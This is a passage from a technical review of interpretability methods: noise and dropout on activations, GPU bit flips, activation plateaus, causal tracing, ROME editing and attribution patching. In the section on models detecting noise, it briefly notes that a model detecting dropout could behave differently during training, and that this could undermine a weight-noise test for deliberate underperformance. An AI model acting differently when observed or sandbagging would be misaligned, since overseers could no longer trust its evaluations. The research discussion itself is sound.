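Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, used relative noise to look for the layers that indicate whether a document was in a model's training data. They ran each model with and without a Wikipedia passage in its prompt and recorded how the activations differed at selected layers. A classifier used these differences to predict whether the passage was old enough to have been in the training data. They scored the classifier by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random training passage above a random newer one, where 0.5 is chance. The noise affected every token in both runs.

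| Model | Layers with noise | AUC without noise | $\varepsilon=0.1$ | $\varepsilon=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 6 | 0.948 | 0.648 | 0.584 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4–8 | 0.948 | 0.540 | 0.557 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 19–23 | 0.948 | 0.915 | 0.893 |
| Mistral 7B | 5 | 0.825 | 0.831 | – |
| Mistral 7B | 0–7 | 0.825 | 0.540 | 0.565 |
| Mistral 7B | 14–22 | 0.825 | 0.800 | 0.780 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28 | 0.957 | 0.956 | – |
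| Llama-3.1-8B | 25–31 | 0.957 | 0.956 | 0.936 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0–7 | 0.957 | 0.570 | 0.552 |

At the lower strength, noise cut the AUC by 0.300 when added to layer 6 of Qwen2.5-14B and by 0.001 when added to layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B. Yu and colleagues suggest that Llama spreads the information over several late layers, so enough remains in the others when one is disturbed. To test this, they added noise to layers 25–31 together and found a drop of 0.021, which they describe as about 20 times the single-layer effect.

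That comparison changes both the number of layers and the noise strength, which was five times as high for the block. At equal strength, the block and the single layer both lost 0.001 AUC. Under the small-noise formula, noise five times as strong should do 25 times the damage even in a single layer. The formula is only a rough guide here because AUC is not a smooth loss, but the experiment gives little evidence that the information is spread out.

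The contrast between Qwen and Llama may also be due more to the depth at which noise was added than to differences between the models. Noise in a block of early layers brought the detector close to chance in all three models. Noise cannot affect earlier layers, so disturbing layer 28 of 32 leaves many of the detector's inputs unchanged, while disturbing layer 6 of 48 alters nearly all of them. In Qwen, noise in layers 19–23 did little damage. Depth does not explain everything, however, since noise in layer 5 of Mistral did no harm. Yu and colleagues also used a single standard deviation for each whole layer, so massive activations may have inflated the noise in some layers more than in others.

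### Random hardware faults

A particle strike or voltage fluctuation can flip a bit in a graphics processor (GPU) while it runs a model. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) flipped random bits during the computation of six models with 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters to imitate such faults. One flip caused a crash or a changed output in 21.7% of runs on average, and eight flips did so in 85.6%. If each of the eight flips independently had a 21.7% chance of causing a failure, 85.9% of runs would fail, so the faults seem to act almost independently.

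Bit flips differ from Gaussian noise because a few of them change a value enormously. One flip turned a value of about 0.2 into $6.8\times10^{37}$. Flipping the bit that most affects a number's size silently changed the output in up to 24% of runs, compared with less than 1% for the low-order bits. The small-noise formula does not apply to errors this large.

Chai and colleagues compared components by measuring how often a fault that altered a component's output also changed the model's output. The unembedding matrix was the most vulnerable in every model, which makes sense because no later layer can absorb an error there. Its rate was above 18% in Qwen3-0.6B. Attention and MLP blocks had rates of roughly 3–6%, and normalisation steps generally stayed below 2%.

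The rate varied more between layers. In Llama 3.2 3B, it was almost 30% for the first layer and then dropped quickly, while most layers of the two Qwen3 models stayed below 5%. Peaks at single layers are uncertain because silent errors were rare. A separate series of 3,000 runs per model produced only 200 of them, so each layer's rate is probably based on few cases. The GPT-2 results also conflict. The larger model was less vulnerable than the smaller one when Chai and colleagues grouped faults by component, but more vulnerable when they grouped them by layer.

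### Models that detect the noise

Noise may not be a neutral probe, because it can do more than blur a component's signal. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues at the research organisation LawZero (2026) tested whether models can also detect the noise. They gave eight models with 8 to 36 billion parameters two sentences, and perturbed the attention and MLP outputs of every layer while the model processed one of them. They then asked the model which sentence had been perturbed. When the perturbation was strong enough, every model answered correctly at least about 80% of the time, and most reached 100%.

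Fornasiere and colleagues tested whether noise simply drew the models towards the disturbed sentence whatever the question, by asking easy questions about content, such as which sentence was about animals. Each model still answered at least 95% of these correctly over a range of noise strengths at which it could also locate the noise. Most models also assigned the disturbed sentence no lower a probability than an undisturbed one, which rules out low probability as the cue for those models.

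The highest strength that passed the 95% test differed almost 70-fold between models. Fornasiere and colleagues used absolute noise, so part of the difference may come from the size of each model's activations. They also tested dropout, which allows a rough check. Dropout at rate $p$ sets each entry to zero with probability $p$ and otherwise divides it by $1-p$. An entry $h_i$ keeps its average value but gains a random error with standard deviation $|h_i|\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, so dropout is a form of relative noise. The last column of the table gives this factor:

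| Model | Highest usable noise | Highest usable dropout rate | Dropout as relative noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.004 | 0.52 | 1.04 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.010 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.014 | 0.68 | 1.46 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.04 | 0.52 | 1.04 |
| Olmo3.1-32B | 0.08 | 0.66 | 1.39 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.22 | 0.54 | 1.08 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 0.27 | 0.86 | 2.48 |

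Measured this way, the models' tolerance differs by a factor of 2.7 instead of almost 70. Dropout and Gaussian noise are different disturbances, but the comparison suggests scale accounts for most of the gap. An absolute noise strength that suits one model could severely disrupt another or leave it unaffected.

Most of the models could also detect noise in a single sentence with nothing to compare it with. At the highest usable strength, most reported a perturbation at least 95.9% of the time, while no model did so more than 12.6% of the time without noise. Telling dropout from noise was much harder. Only Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B got steadily better at it as the perturbations grew stronger, although most of the others improved after seeing labelled examples. Olmo3.1-32B became able to locate a perturbation late in pretraining, before any training to follow instructions.

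A noisy activation therefore carries the information that it has been disturbed, and later layers can use this. Noise could then do damage through the model's reaction to it as well as through the loss of the original signal. So far there is little evidence that this distorts ordinary experiments. The models reported the noise when asked about it, and the same noise barely changed their answers to easy questions. However, those questions had one-word answers, and a long chain of reasoning offers more chances for a reaction to affect the result. An experimenter can check for such a reaction by adding the same noise to a passage the task does not depend on.

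Fornasiere and colleagues are more concerned about dropout, which some developers apply during training but not afterwards. A model that detected dropout could learn to behave differently during training. Detection might also affect a test by Tice and colleagues (2025) that adds noise to a model's weights to expose deliberate underperformance, although the LawZero experiments disturbed only activations.

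## Why models absorb small disturbances in some directions and not others

Random noise can miss the direction in which the loss is most sensitive. In the earlier example with a curvature of 100 along one of 1,000 dimensions, a random disturbance of length 1 raises the loss by about 0.05 on average, while a disturbance of the same length along the sensitive direction raises it by 50.

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that 86–94% of a random disturbance falls in directions that do not affect the output, at least for small changes. For small Gaussian noise with covariance $\Sigma$, *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) gives the expected KL divergence as $\tfrac12\mathrm{tr}(F\Sigma)$, where the matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the predictions are in each direction. Noise therefore changes the predictions more when more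 of its variance is in the sensitive directions. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found that disturbances in directions drawn with the covariance of real activations changed GPT-2 small's predictions more than disturbances in uniformly random directions.

### Plateaus around real activations

As a disturbance grows, the output often barely changes at first and then shifts abruptly. The flat range is called an activation plateau. In *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) took the last token's residual stream vector after the first layer of GPT-2 small and rotated it in random directions without changing its length. The KL divergence from the original output hardly rose until the rotation reached about 40°. When they started from a random vector with the mean and covariance of real activations, the output began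 to change immediately.

According to the report, this may only show that GPT-2 behaves strangely off-distribution. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova et al., 2024) tested more realistic starting points built from sparse autoencoder features. Even when these features matched those of a real activation in how often they occur and in the angles between them, the plateau was less flat than around the real activation. A plausible mixture of features is therefore not enough to produce a full plateau.

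### Moving from one prompt to another

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved activations between two prompts, A and B. They recorded the stream after the first layer at the last token of each prompt, then ran the model on prompt A with a blend of the two in its place:

$$h(t)=h_A+t\,(h_B-h_A),\qquad 0\le t\le1$$

At 50 values of $t$, they measured the distance between the last layer's output and its normal value on A, as a fraction of that distance at $t=1$.

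One pair was "The house at the end of the street was very", which Qwen2-0.5B continues with "quiet", and the same text with "in" in place of "very", which it continues with "a". The output stayed close to its value for the first prompt, jumped, and then stayed close to its value for the second. Janiak and colleagues call the flat areas stable regions. For "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the curve was almost straight, which they interpret as movement within one region. That interpretation is less certain, because dividing each curve by its own final value removes information about how much the output changed in total. The contrast between similar and dissimilar prompts was also weaker in larger Qwen2 models.

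Janiak and colleagues then used 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from books. Among Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the jump was steeper in larger models. It was almost absent in untrained models and became steeper during training, though the steepening levelled off sooner in OLMo-1B than in OLMo-7B. They saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

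Later layers create the plateaus step by step. In *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) found that plateaus in GPT-2 Large were flatter when there were more layers between the blend and the measurement. An invented example shows how this can happen. Let $u$ be the position between A ($u=0$) and B ($u=1$), and suppose each layer changes $u$ to $3u^2-2u^3$. Over four layers, a starting value of 0.3 becomes 0.22, 0.12, 0.04 and then 0.005. A starting value of 0.7 ends at 0.995, and a starting value of 0.5 remains 0.5.

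To find which blocks caused the plateaus, Shinkle and Heimersheim held the output of every attention block at its average along the path from A to B. This had little effect, but doing the same to the MLP blocks removed the plateaus completely. A version of the model without its normalisation steps had nearly the same plateaus as the original.

*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) gives more direct evidence that later layers counteract a disturbance. After the researchers added a vector to the residual stream, the change along that vector's direction decayed roughly exponentially over the following layers. Layers only add to the stream, so the added vector would have persisted unless later layers wrote something opposite to it. The stream's overall direction also returned towards normal, though growth of the stream could explain that.

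### More features than dimensions

One explanation for this cancellation starts from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as "mentions a dog". Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write the activation as a sum $h=\sum_i f_iw_i$, where $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $w_i$ is its direction. If the directions have length 1, reading feature $i$ along its own direction gives

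$$w_i\cdot h=f_i+\sum_{j\neq i}f_j\,(w_i\cdot w_j)$$

The second term is interference from other features. It would be zero if all the feature directions were perpendicular, but a space can have only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. For example, three features can share a plane with their directions 120° apart, but turning one fully on then gives a reading of −0.5 for each of the other two.

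Interference becomes a bigger problem when a network computes with these features over many layers. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) designed networks that compute whether both features in each possible pair are present. Each neuron detects whether at least two features from a random subset are on, and averaging the outputs of the neurons that cover a given pair indicates whether both of its features are present. This design uses far fewer neurons than there are pairs.

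The small errors in these answers could grow exponentially over many layers, so Hänni and colleagues alternate the computing layers with error-correction layers that reduce the interference. A network of width $d$ can then emulate a logical circuit of width roughly $d^{1.5}$ on almost all inputs with few active features.

Error correction of this kind would produce plateaus. GPT-2 small's activations have 768 dimensions, so a random disturbance of length $r$ typically shifts the reading of any one feature by about $r/\sqrt{768}$, or $r/28$. A correction step could erase many such small shifts. A disturbance of the same length along one feature's direction shifts that feature's reading by $r$, and the correction step is much less likely to erase a shift that large.

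Correcting small disturbances would also leave a network open to carefully aimed ones. Shi and colleagues describe how small pushes along many overlapping directions can add up when the network reads a single feature. In one toy model, vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed.

Heimersheim and Mendel's first test of whether feature directions are more sensitive was flawed. Pushing an activation towards another real activation changed the output sooner than pushing it towards a random vector, but both pushes partly subtracted the original activation, which does unusual damage by itself. Lee and Heimersheim instead used the difference between two unrelated activations as the direction. Real and random activations then gave nearly the same result, provided the random ones had a realistic covariance. In a later note in the original report, Heimersheim and Mendel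 say they are less confident in their finding about directions.

### Pure directions against mixtures

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, compared candidate feature directions with mixtures of them. They rotated an activation $h$ by an angle $\alpha$ towards a direction $d$ of length 1, perpendicular to $h$:

$$h(\alpha)=\cos\alpha\;h+\sin\alpha\,\|h\|\,d$$

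This keeps the length of $h$ fixed. In their main experiments, they did this in layer 2 at the last token of 30 short web texts and measured how far the stream had moved by the second-to-last layer. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest $\alpha$ at which the median movement exceeds a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set this threshold at half the largest movement that both directions could each produce alone.

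They then mixed two perpendicular directions, $d(\varphi)=\cos\varphi\,d_1+\sin\varphi\,d_2$, and found the plateau-breaking angle for each mixture. They modelled the response to a disturbance $v$ as

$$R(v)=F\Big(\sum_i c_i\,|u_i\cdot v|^p\Big)$$

where the $u_i$ are candidate directions, the $c_i$ are their sensitivities, and $F$ can be flat at first to allow for a plateau. If $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are the plateau-breaking angles for the two pure directions, the angle for a mixture satisfies

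$$\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\cos\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}\right)^p+\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2}\right)^p=1$$

When $p=2$ and the two directions are equally sensitive, the response depends only on the disturbance's length within their plane, by Pythagoras' theorem. Every mixture of the two directions then leaves the plateau at the same angle, so the original pair behaves like any other perpendicular pair in that plane.

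Directions can still differ in sensitivity when $p=2$, as in the example with a curvature of 100. But the response then depends on a single matrix, so sensitivity varies smoothly with direction. The matrix has at most as many perpendicular principal directions as there are dimensions, so it cannot single out every feature when there are more features than dimensions.

When $p$ is above 2, the model responds less to a mixture than its response to the pure directions would suggest. For an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions, $\sin\alpha$ must be larger than for either one alone by a factor of $2^{1/2-1/p}$:

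| $p$ | 2 | 2.3 | 3 | 3.4 | Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra size needed | 0% | 4.6% | 12.2% | 15.3% | 41.4% |

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested three kinds of candidate feature. Contrastive directions are average differences between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". MELBO directions come from an algorithm that searches for the largest effect on later layers, and the third kind comes from a sparse autoencoder. The controls were principal components (the directions along which activations vary most), random directions, and average differences between unrelated prompts. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B:

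| Directions | Mean $p$ | 95% interval | Median $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 2.30 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 2.19 |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 2.16 |
| Unrelated differences | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 2.02 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 1.97 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 2.02 |

The evidence is strongest for contrastive directions, while the interval for MELBO only just excludes 2. Contrastive directions also gave a $p$ of about 2.3 across six models from different families. The median stayed between 2.11 and 2.50 when the researchers varied the model, layers, threshold and measure of damage. Rotating contrastive directions towards random ones steadily lowered $p$ from about 2.4 to 2.0.

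The effect is consistent but small. At $p=2.3$, an evenly mixed disturbance needs to be only about 5% larger than one along a pure direction to change the output equally. Directions differed far more in overall sensitivity, by a factor of up to about 70 measured by KL divergence, but such differences would also be possible at $p=2$.

### Error correction and its rivals

The small exponent could mean that the candidate directions only approximate the model's real features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this with a toy network of 1,024 neurons that removes noise from up to 16,384 known features. The exponent $p$ was between 3 and 3.4 along the true feature directions, 2.3–2.6 along directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them, and 2 along random directions.

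A language model could therefore have a value of 2.3 even if the value for its true features is much higher. But the toy network has random weights with a few tuned settings, and its nonlinear function suppresses small inputs by design. It shows that the method can detect error correction but doesn't establish that language models perform it.

Small networks can learn to compute in superposition, depending on how they are trained. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) describes a network of 50 neurons trained to apply a simple nonlinear function to 100 features. According to Shi and colleagues, the network handled half the features and ignored the rest when the training penalty was the squared error. When the penalty was the fourth power of the error, it spread each feature over five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features.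 Language models are trained with neither penalty, so it remains open which solution they learn.

Plateaus may also have other causes. Training could make a model robust to small changes without the model correcting individual features. Or real activations could lie on a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the stream, and later layers could push disturbed activations back towards it. Giglemiani and colleagues' result fits the second explanation, since their synthetic activations could contain realistic features and still lie off the surface.

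The finding that contrastive directions stand out from their mixtures holds under either alternative, but a direction can stand out without being a feature. In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with the highest $p$ and found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

### Choosing what to perturb or ablate

If a model uses superposition, a single neuron may be a poor unit to ablate. In the 50-neuron network, zeroing one neuron would damage part of the signal for ten or more features. The results for language models support testing candidate directions as well as neurons and heads, using differences between unrelated prompts as a control. They do not show that directions are always better to ablate than neurons or heads, because the researchers did not apply the mixture test to neurons or heads.

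An experimenter may also be able to read a concept from a direction that the model doesn't use. Hänni and colleagues proved that sufficiently wide random networks already make combinations of features readable, although later layers haven't been trained to use them. Disturbing a direction tests whether the model's output depends on it.

Plateaus also complicate comparisons between noise and ablation. Weak noise in an important component may do no damage because later layers absorb it. Ablation subtracts the original activation, and Lee and Heimersheim found that perturbations that include this subtraction do more damage than others of the same length. They connect this to Jack Lindsey's observation that removing a sparse autoencoder feature affects the output much more than doubling it.

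## Corrupting the input with noise and restoring one part at a time

In causal tracing, an experimenter uses noise to make a model fail, then looks for activations that can restore the right answer. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to find where a model recalls facts. Causal tracing is a form of activation patching, in which an experimenter copies an activation from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes to match.

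### Three runs

Take the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", which a good model continues with "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the experimenter saves every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". The other words keep their normal embeddings.
3. In the restored run, the experimenter adds the same noise but puts back one clean activation, at one token and one layer. Everything after it recomputes.

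If $p$ is the probability of the right answer in each run, then

$$\text{total effect}=p_{\text{clean}}-p_{\text{corrupted}},\qquad \text{indirect effect}=p_{\text{restored}}-p_{\text{corrupted}}$$

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run. Suppose that restoring one activation raises it to 0.601 (an invented value). The total effect is then 0.922 and the indirect effect is 0.600, so restoring that activation recovers 65% of the probability lost to the noise.

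Meng and colleagues set the standard deviation of the noise to three times that of the model's token embeddings. Noise with the same standard deviation as the embeddings barely lowered the probability, which left too little to restore. They repeated each trace with ten draws of noise. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, so a ten-token prompt has 480 places to restore the residual stream, and a full trace takes 4,800 restored runs.

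### Enough to restore the answer

Restoring an activation tests whether it is sufficient to recover the prediction, rather than whether it is necessary, so tracing can reveal interchangeable components that ablating one at a time would miss. But a restored activation also brings back the results of the earlier computation that produced it. For example, restoring the last layer's output at the last token always recovers the full prediction, whatever that layer does. Tracing the residual stream therefore shows the layers where the answer is available, which may be well after the layers that retrieved it.

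To separate the two, Meng and colleagues restored the stream at one layer while holding the MLP blocks at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers then had no effect, while restoring higher layers worked almost as well as before. Holding the attention blocks at their corrupted values did not produce this pattern. This is evidence that the middle MLP blocks are also necessary, since clean information about the subject has to pass through them before it can produce the answer.

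### Where the model recalls a fact

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. Adding noise to the input lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. The table shows where restoring different activations raised that probability most.

| Restored activation | Token | Layers | Indirect effect, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | Last of the subject | 15 | 8.7 |
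| MLP outputs | Last of the subject | Ten, around 17 | 6.6 |
| Attention outputs | Last of the subject | Ten | 1.6 |
| Attention outputs | Last of the prompt | Ten, around 32 | 8.0 |

The effect at the end of the prompt is unsurprising, because the model makes its prediction there. The discovery was the peak at the last token of the subject, the first point where the model has processed the whole name. Meng and colleagues proposed that middle MLP blocks recall properties of the subject there and that later attention copies them to the end of the prompt. There are exceptions, such as "Windows Media Player", where the decisive token was "Windows".

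Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found the same MLP site in the early to middle layers of four newer models (Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and the diffusion models LLaDA and Dream). They confirmed this by disabling MLP blocks. The peaks were weaker in the diffusion models, even for facts that both kinds of model were equally confident about.

### Noise or another subject

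An experimenter can also corrupt a prompt without noise, by swapping the subject for another of the same length, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". The corrupted prompt is ordinary text with its own right answer, "Rome". Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, restoring five neighbouring MLP blocks at a time at the last subject token. The effect had a clear peak near layer 16 with noise, but no such peak stood out with token replacement, whether they measured probability or logit difference. Across several window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with token replacement.

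The two corruptions also gave different results for attention heads. On IOI prompts, Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second mention of the giver, either with noise or by replacing it with the other name. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they measured probability, replacement detected one of the three name movers and three of the four S-inhibition heads. Noise detected no name movers, two S-inhibition heads, and a duplicate token head that replacement missed. When they measured logit difference, the only difference was that duplicate token head.

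Results differed more on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17", where the model should continue with a number above 45. When effects were measured by probability, replacement identified heads 7.10, 8.11 and 9.1, all of which earlier researchers had found by more careful methods. Noise identified 7.10, 9.1 and five other heads, but missed 8.11.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model off-distribution, and tested this on the name movers. On clean IOI prompts, these heads put 58% of their attention on the right name. After token replacement, they behave normally, with the two names' roles exchanged. After noise, they put 26% on the right name and 21% on the other. This split could also be a sensible response to losing the information about which name was repeated, so it is weak evidence by itself.

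A second, more convincing test restored the clean outputs of the S-inhibition heads, which should repair the prediction because these heads normally determine where the name movers attend. Doing so recovered the whole logit difference after token replacement but only about half after noise, so noise had evidently disturbed something else that the name movers rely on. Noise also made head 0.10, a duplicate token head that normally helps, look harmful.

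None of this shows that the noise peak for facts is false, and Zhang and Nanda don't claim it is. When token replacement changes the subject to the Colosseum, the unrestored layers may recall "Rome", which would compete with the restored "Paris". Noise doesn't introduce a competing answer, so we should expect a higher peak even if noise causes no other disruption. Noise also doesn't always give the higher peak. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the peak was up to four times sharper with token replacement. The two methods nearly agreed on multiplication.

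Zhang and Nanda recommend token replacement wherever a matching prompt exists, and noise only otherwise. They also recommend trying corruption on different tokens. They missed most of the name movers when they corrupted the second mention of the giver, but found all three when they replaced the first two names with unrelated ones and measured logit difference.

Li and Janson corrupt the subject in a third way, by replacing its embeddings with an optimal constant. Restoring attention layers 30–34 at the last token of GPT-2 XL then recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while the highest recovery with noise was 20.2%. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 1.7%, compared with 7.0% with noise. They tune the constant so that each restoration works as well as possible, which partly explains the high peak. The low values are more informative, because those layers did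 not look important even with a constant tuned to favour them.

### Restoring several layers at once

Meng and colleagues restored ten MLP blocks together because restoring one block generally had a negligible effect. To check how this affects the results, Zhang and Nanda restored each block alone, added up the effects of neighbouring blocks, and compared the sum with the effect of restoring the same blocks together. The peak effect of joint restoration was 1.40 times the sum for windows of three blocks, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. With single blocks, the peak at layer 15 was fairly weak.

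Several layers may together produce an effect that none produces alone. Restoring neighbouring layers also stops corrupted information from re-entering between them. In either case, the peak reflects the joint effect of a window of layers and does not establish that the layer at its centre stores the fact. Zhang and Nanda advise starting with single layers and using windows only when the individual effects are small.

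### From finding a fact to changing it

Meng and colleagues tested their account by rewriting facts in the layers they had identified. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats an MLP block's down-projection $W$ as a memory that turns a key into a value. The key $k_*$ is the block's neuron values at the last subject token. The new value $v_*$ is an output, found by gradient descent, that makes the model give the desired answer. ROME then changes the weights to

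$$\hat W=W+\frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

Multiplying both sides by $k_*$ gives $\hat Wk_*=Wk_*+(v_*-Wk_*)=v_*$, so the subject now retrieves the new fact. The matrix $C$ records which neuron values occur together in ordinary text and helps limit the effect on other memories.

Hase and colleagues cast doubt on whether ROME's success at editing facts confirms that tracing had found where those facts were. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, edited each one at several layers, and scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the maximum possible increase. Many facts had their strongest tracing effect in layers 1–3 or 16–20, yet editing layer 6 worked for nearly all of them. At that layer, edits were slightly less successful for facts with stronger tracing effects (a correlation of −0.13).

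Hase and colleagues found that the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. These figures partly reflect a ceiling, because the average score was above 96% at every layer they tested except the last, which left tracing little variation to explain. But tracing also added little when they tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact. In those tests, layer choice explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the task was to make the model give the right answer despite noise on the subject, which closely resembles tracing.

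They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, so an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. On this view, tracing shows where the model carries information but doesn't determine where to intervene.

Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) give an example in *KnowledgeDebugger* that fits this explanation. After they edited layer 17 of GPT-2 XL to place Elon Musk's birth in Germany, the logit lens showed "Germany" as the leading prediction by layer 24. In the unedited model, the first sign of South Africa appeared only at layer 39, so the edit produced the new answer without following the usual route.

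Benz and colleagues also found that rewording a fact can change the layer where its trace peaks. For three wordings of the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, the traces peaked at layers 16, 12 and 20. If this is common, a single trace is a noisy measurement of a fact's location and would predict edit success poorly even if each fact had a fixed location. They report only a few cases, so it is unknown how common this is.

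### What a successful edit proves

An intervention can succeed through a path that the model never normally uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) gives a small example. A network turns its input $x$ into three hidden values, $(x,0,x)$, and outputs twice the second value plus the third, so its output equals $x$. The first value has no effect on the output, and the second is always zero.

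Patching the activation for input 1, $(1,0,1)$, with the activation for input 5, $(5,0,5)$, only along the direction $(1,1,0)$ gives $(3,2,1)$, so the output is $2\times2+1=5$. The patch changes the answer as intended, even though it leaves the third value, which normally carries the signal, unchanged. The paper finds a similar direction in an MLP block of GPT-2 small that contributes little to the indirect object task. Patching the whole block did not reduce the logit difference, but patching that single direction reduced it by 46.7%. The paper argues that rank-one edits can work in the same way, which would explain why they succeed in layers where tracing does not locate the fact.

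Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested whether successfully editing attention heads shows that a behaviour is located in them. They tried to make Alpaca-7B answer questions more truthfully by changing the outputs of 16 of its 1,024 heads, chosen because a classifier could predict truthfulness from their outputs. When the edit simply added a vector, these heads worked much better than random sets of 16. When they optimised the edit by training, random sets often worked just as well, and both did about as well as fine-tuning that wasn't restricted to a few heads. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time and found five that were each as effective. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the behaviour is located in the edited heads, unless edits optimised the same way fail in other heads.

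Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that knowing the location helps, but that tracing often finds the wrong parts. A method that scores components by their effect on the output may favour those that extract and format an answer over those that look it up. For facts about athletes, they instead looked for the MLP layers where a classifier suddenly became able to read the athlete's sport, and fine-tuned only those layers in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

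The advantage appeared when Guo and colleagues tested the edits in new ways. On multiple-choice questions, models edited in the lookup layers gave the new answer far more often than models edited elsewhere. They also retrained the edited models on half of the original facts and tested them on the other half. Models edited in the layers identified by tracing regained up to 63% of the accuracy, compared with about 20% for models edited in the lookup layers. The choice of layers mattered much less when the task was to change the sport of every athlete who played a particular sport. Retraining was informative for only one of their tasks, because in the others the old facts came back too easily or not at all.

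These results suggest that tracing has limited use in editing, because it is better at indicating which token and kind of component to edit than which layer. In the two diffusion models, Park and Jo found that edits worked best at the last subject token and much less well at tokens after the subject. The best layers only partly overlapped with those found by tracing, so Park and Jo chose layers by testing edits directly.

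Locating a failure does not make it easy to repair, even when restoring activations corrects it on individual problems. Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, studied school maths problems that models solved in the original wording but failed when a name was changed or "$5" became "5 dollars". They copied activations from the original problem into the reworded one, a layer at a time. This corrected 43 of 60 failures in Llama-3-8B, 3 of 60 in Mistral-7B and none in Qwen2.5-7B. Lasting repairs that adjusted selected layers for all problems at once corrected at most 12.2%, 5.2% and 7.2% of failures respectively.

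### Estimating every effect from one gradient

Activation patching needs a separate run for every component. For the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, that means 1,024 patched runs for each pair of prompts. Attribution patching estimates all of the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. Let $M$ be the measure of interest, such as logit difference, and let $a$ be a component's activation. For a small change, $M$ is nearly linear in $a$, so

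$$M(a_{\text{clean}})-M(a_{\text{corrupted}})\approx(a_{\text{clean}}-a_{\text{corrupted}})\cdot\left.\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\right|_{\text{corrupted}}$$

A forward pass on each prompt gives both activations for every component, and a backward pass on the corrupted prompt gives every gradient. If a two-number activation changes by $(0.3,0.1)$ and the gradient is $(2,-1)$, the estimated effect is $0.6-0.1=0.5$.

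The estimate fails when the output does not change linearly between the two activations. For example, the invented layer that produced a plateau earlier changes $u$ to $3u^2-2u^3$. Its slope at $u=0$ is zero, so attribution patching predicts that moving $u$ from 0 to 1 has no effect, but the output rises by 1. For a move from 0.5 to 1, it predicts a rise of 0.75, but the output rises by 0.5. Averaging the slope at ten points between 0 and 1 gives an estimate of 1.005 for the full move, but takes ten backward passes. Attribution patching can also miss a dormant backup head, because the head's gradient can be zero.

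The approximation should therefore work better for one head's output, which is a small part of the residual stream, than for the whole stream. Heavy noise on the subject is a poor starting point because the gradient is then computed on a model that may already be off-distribution.

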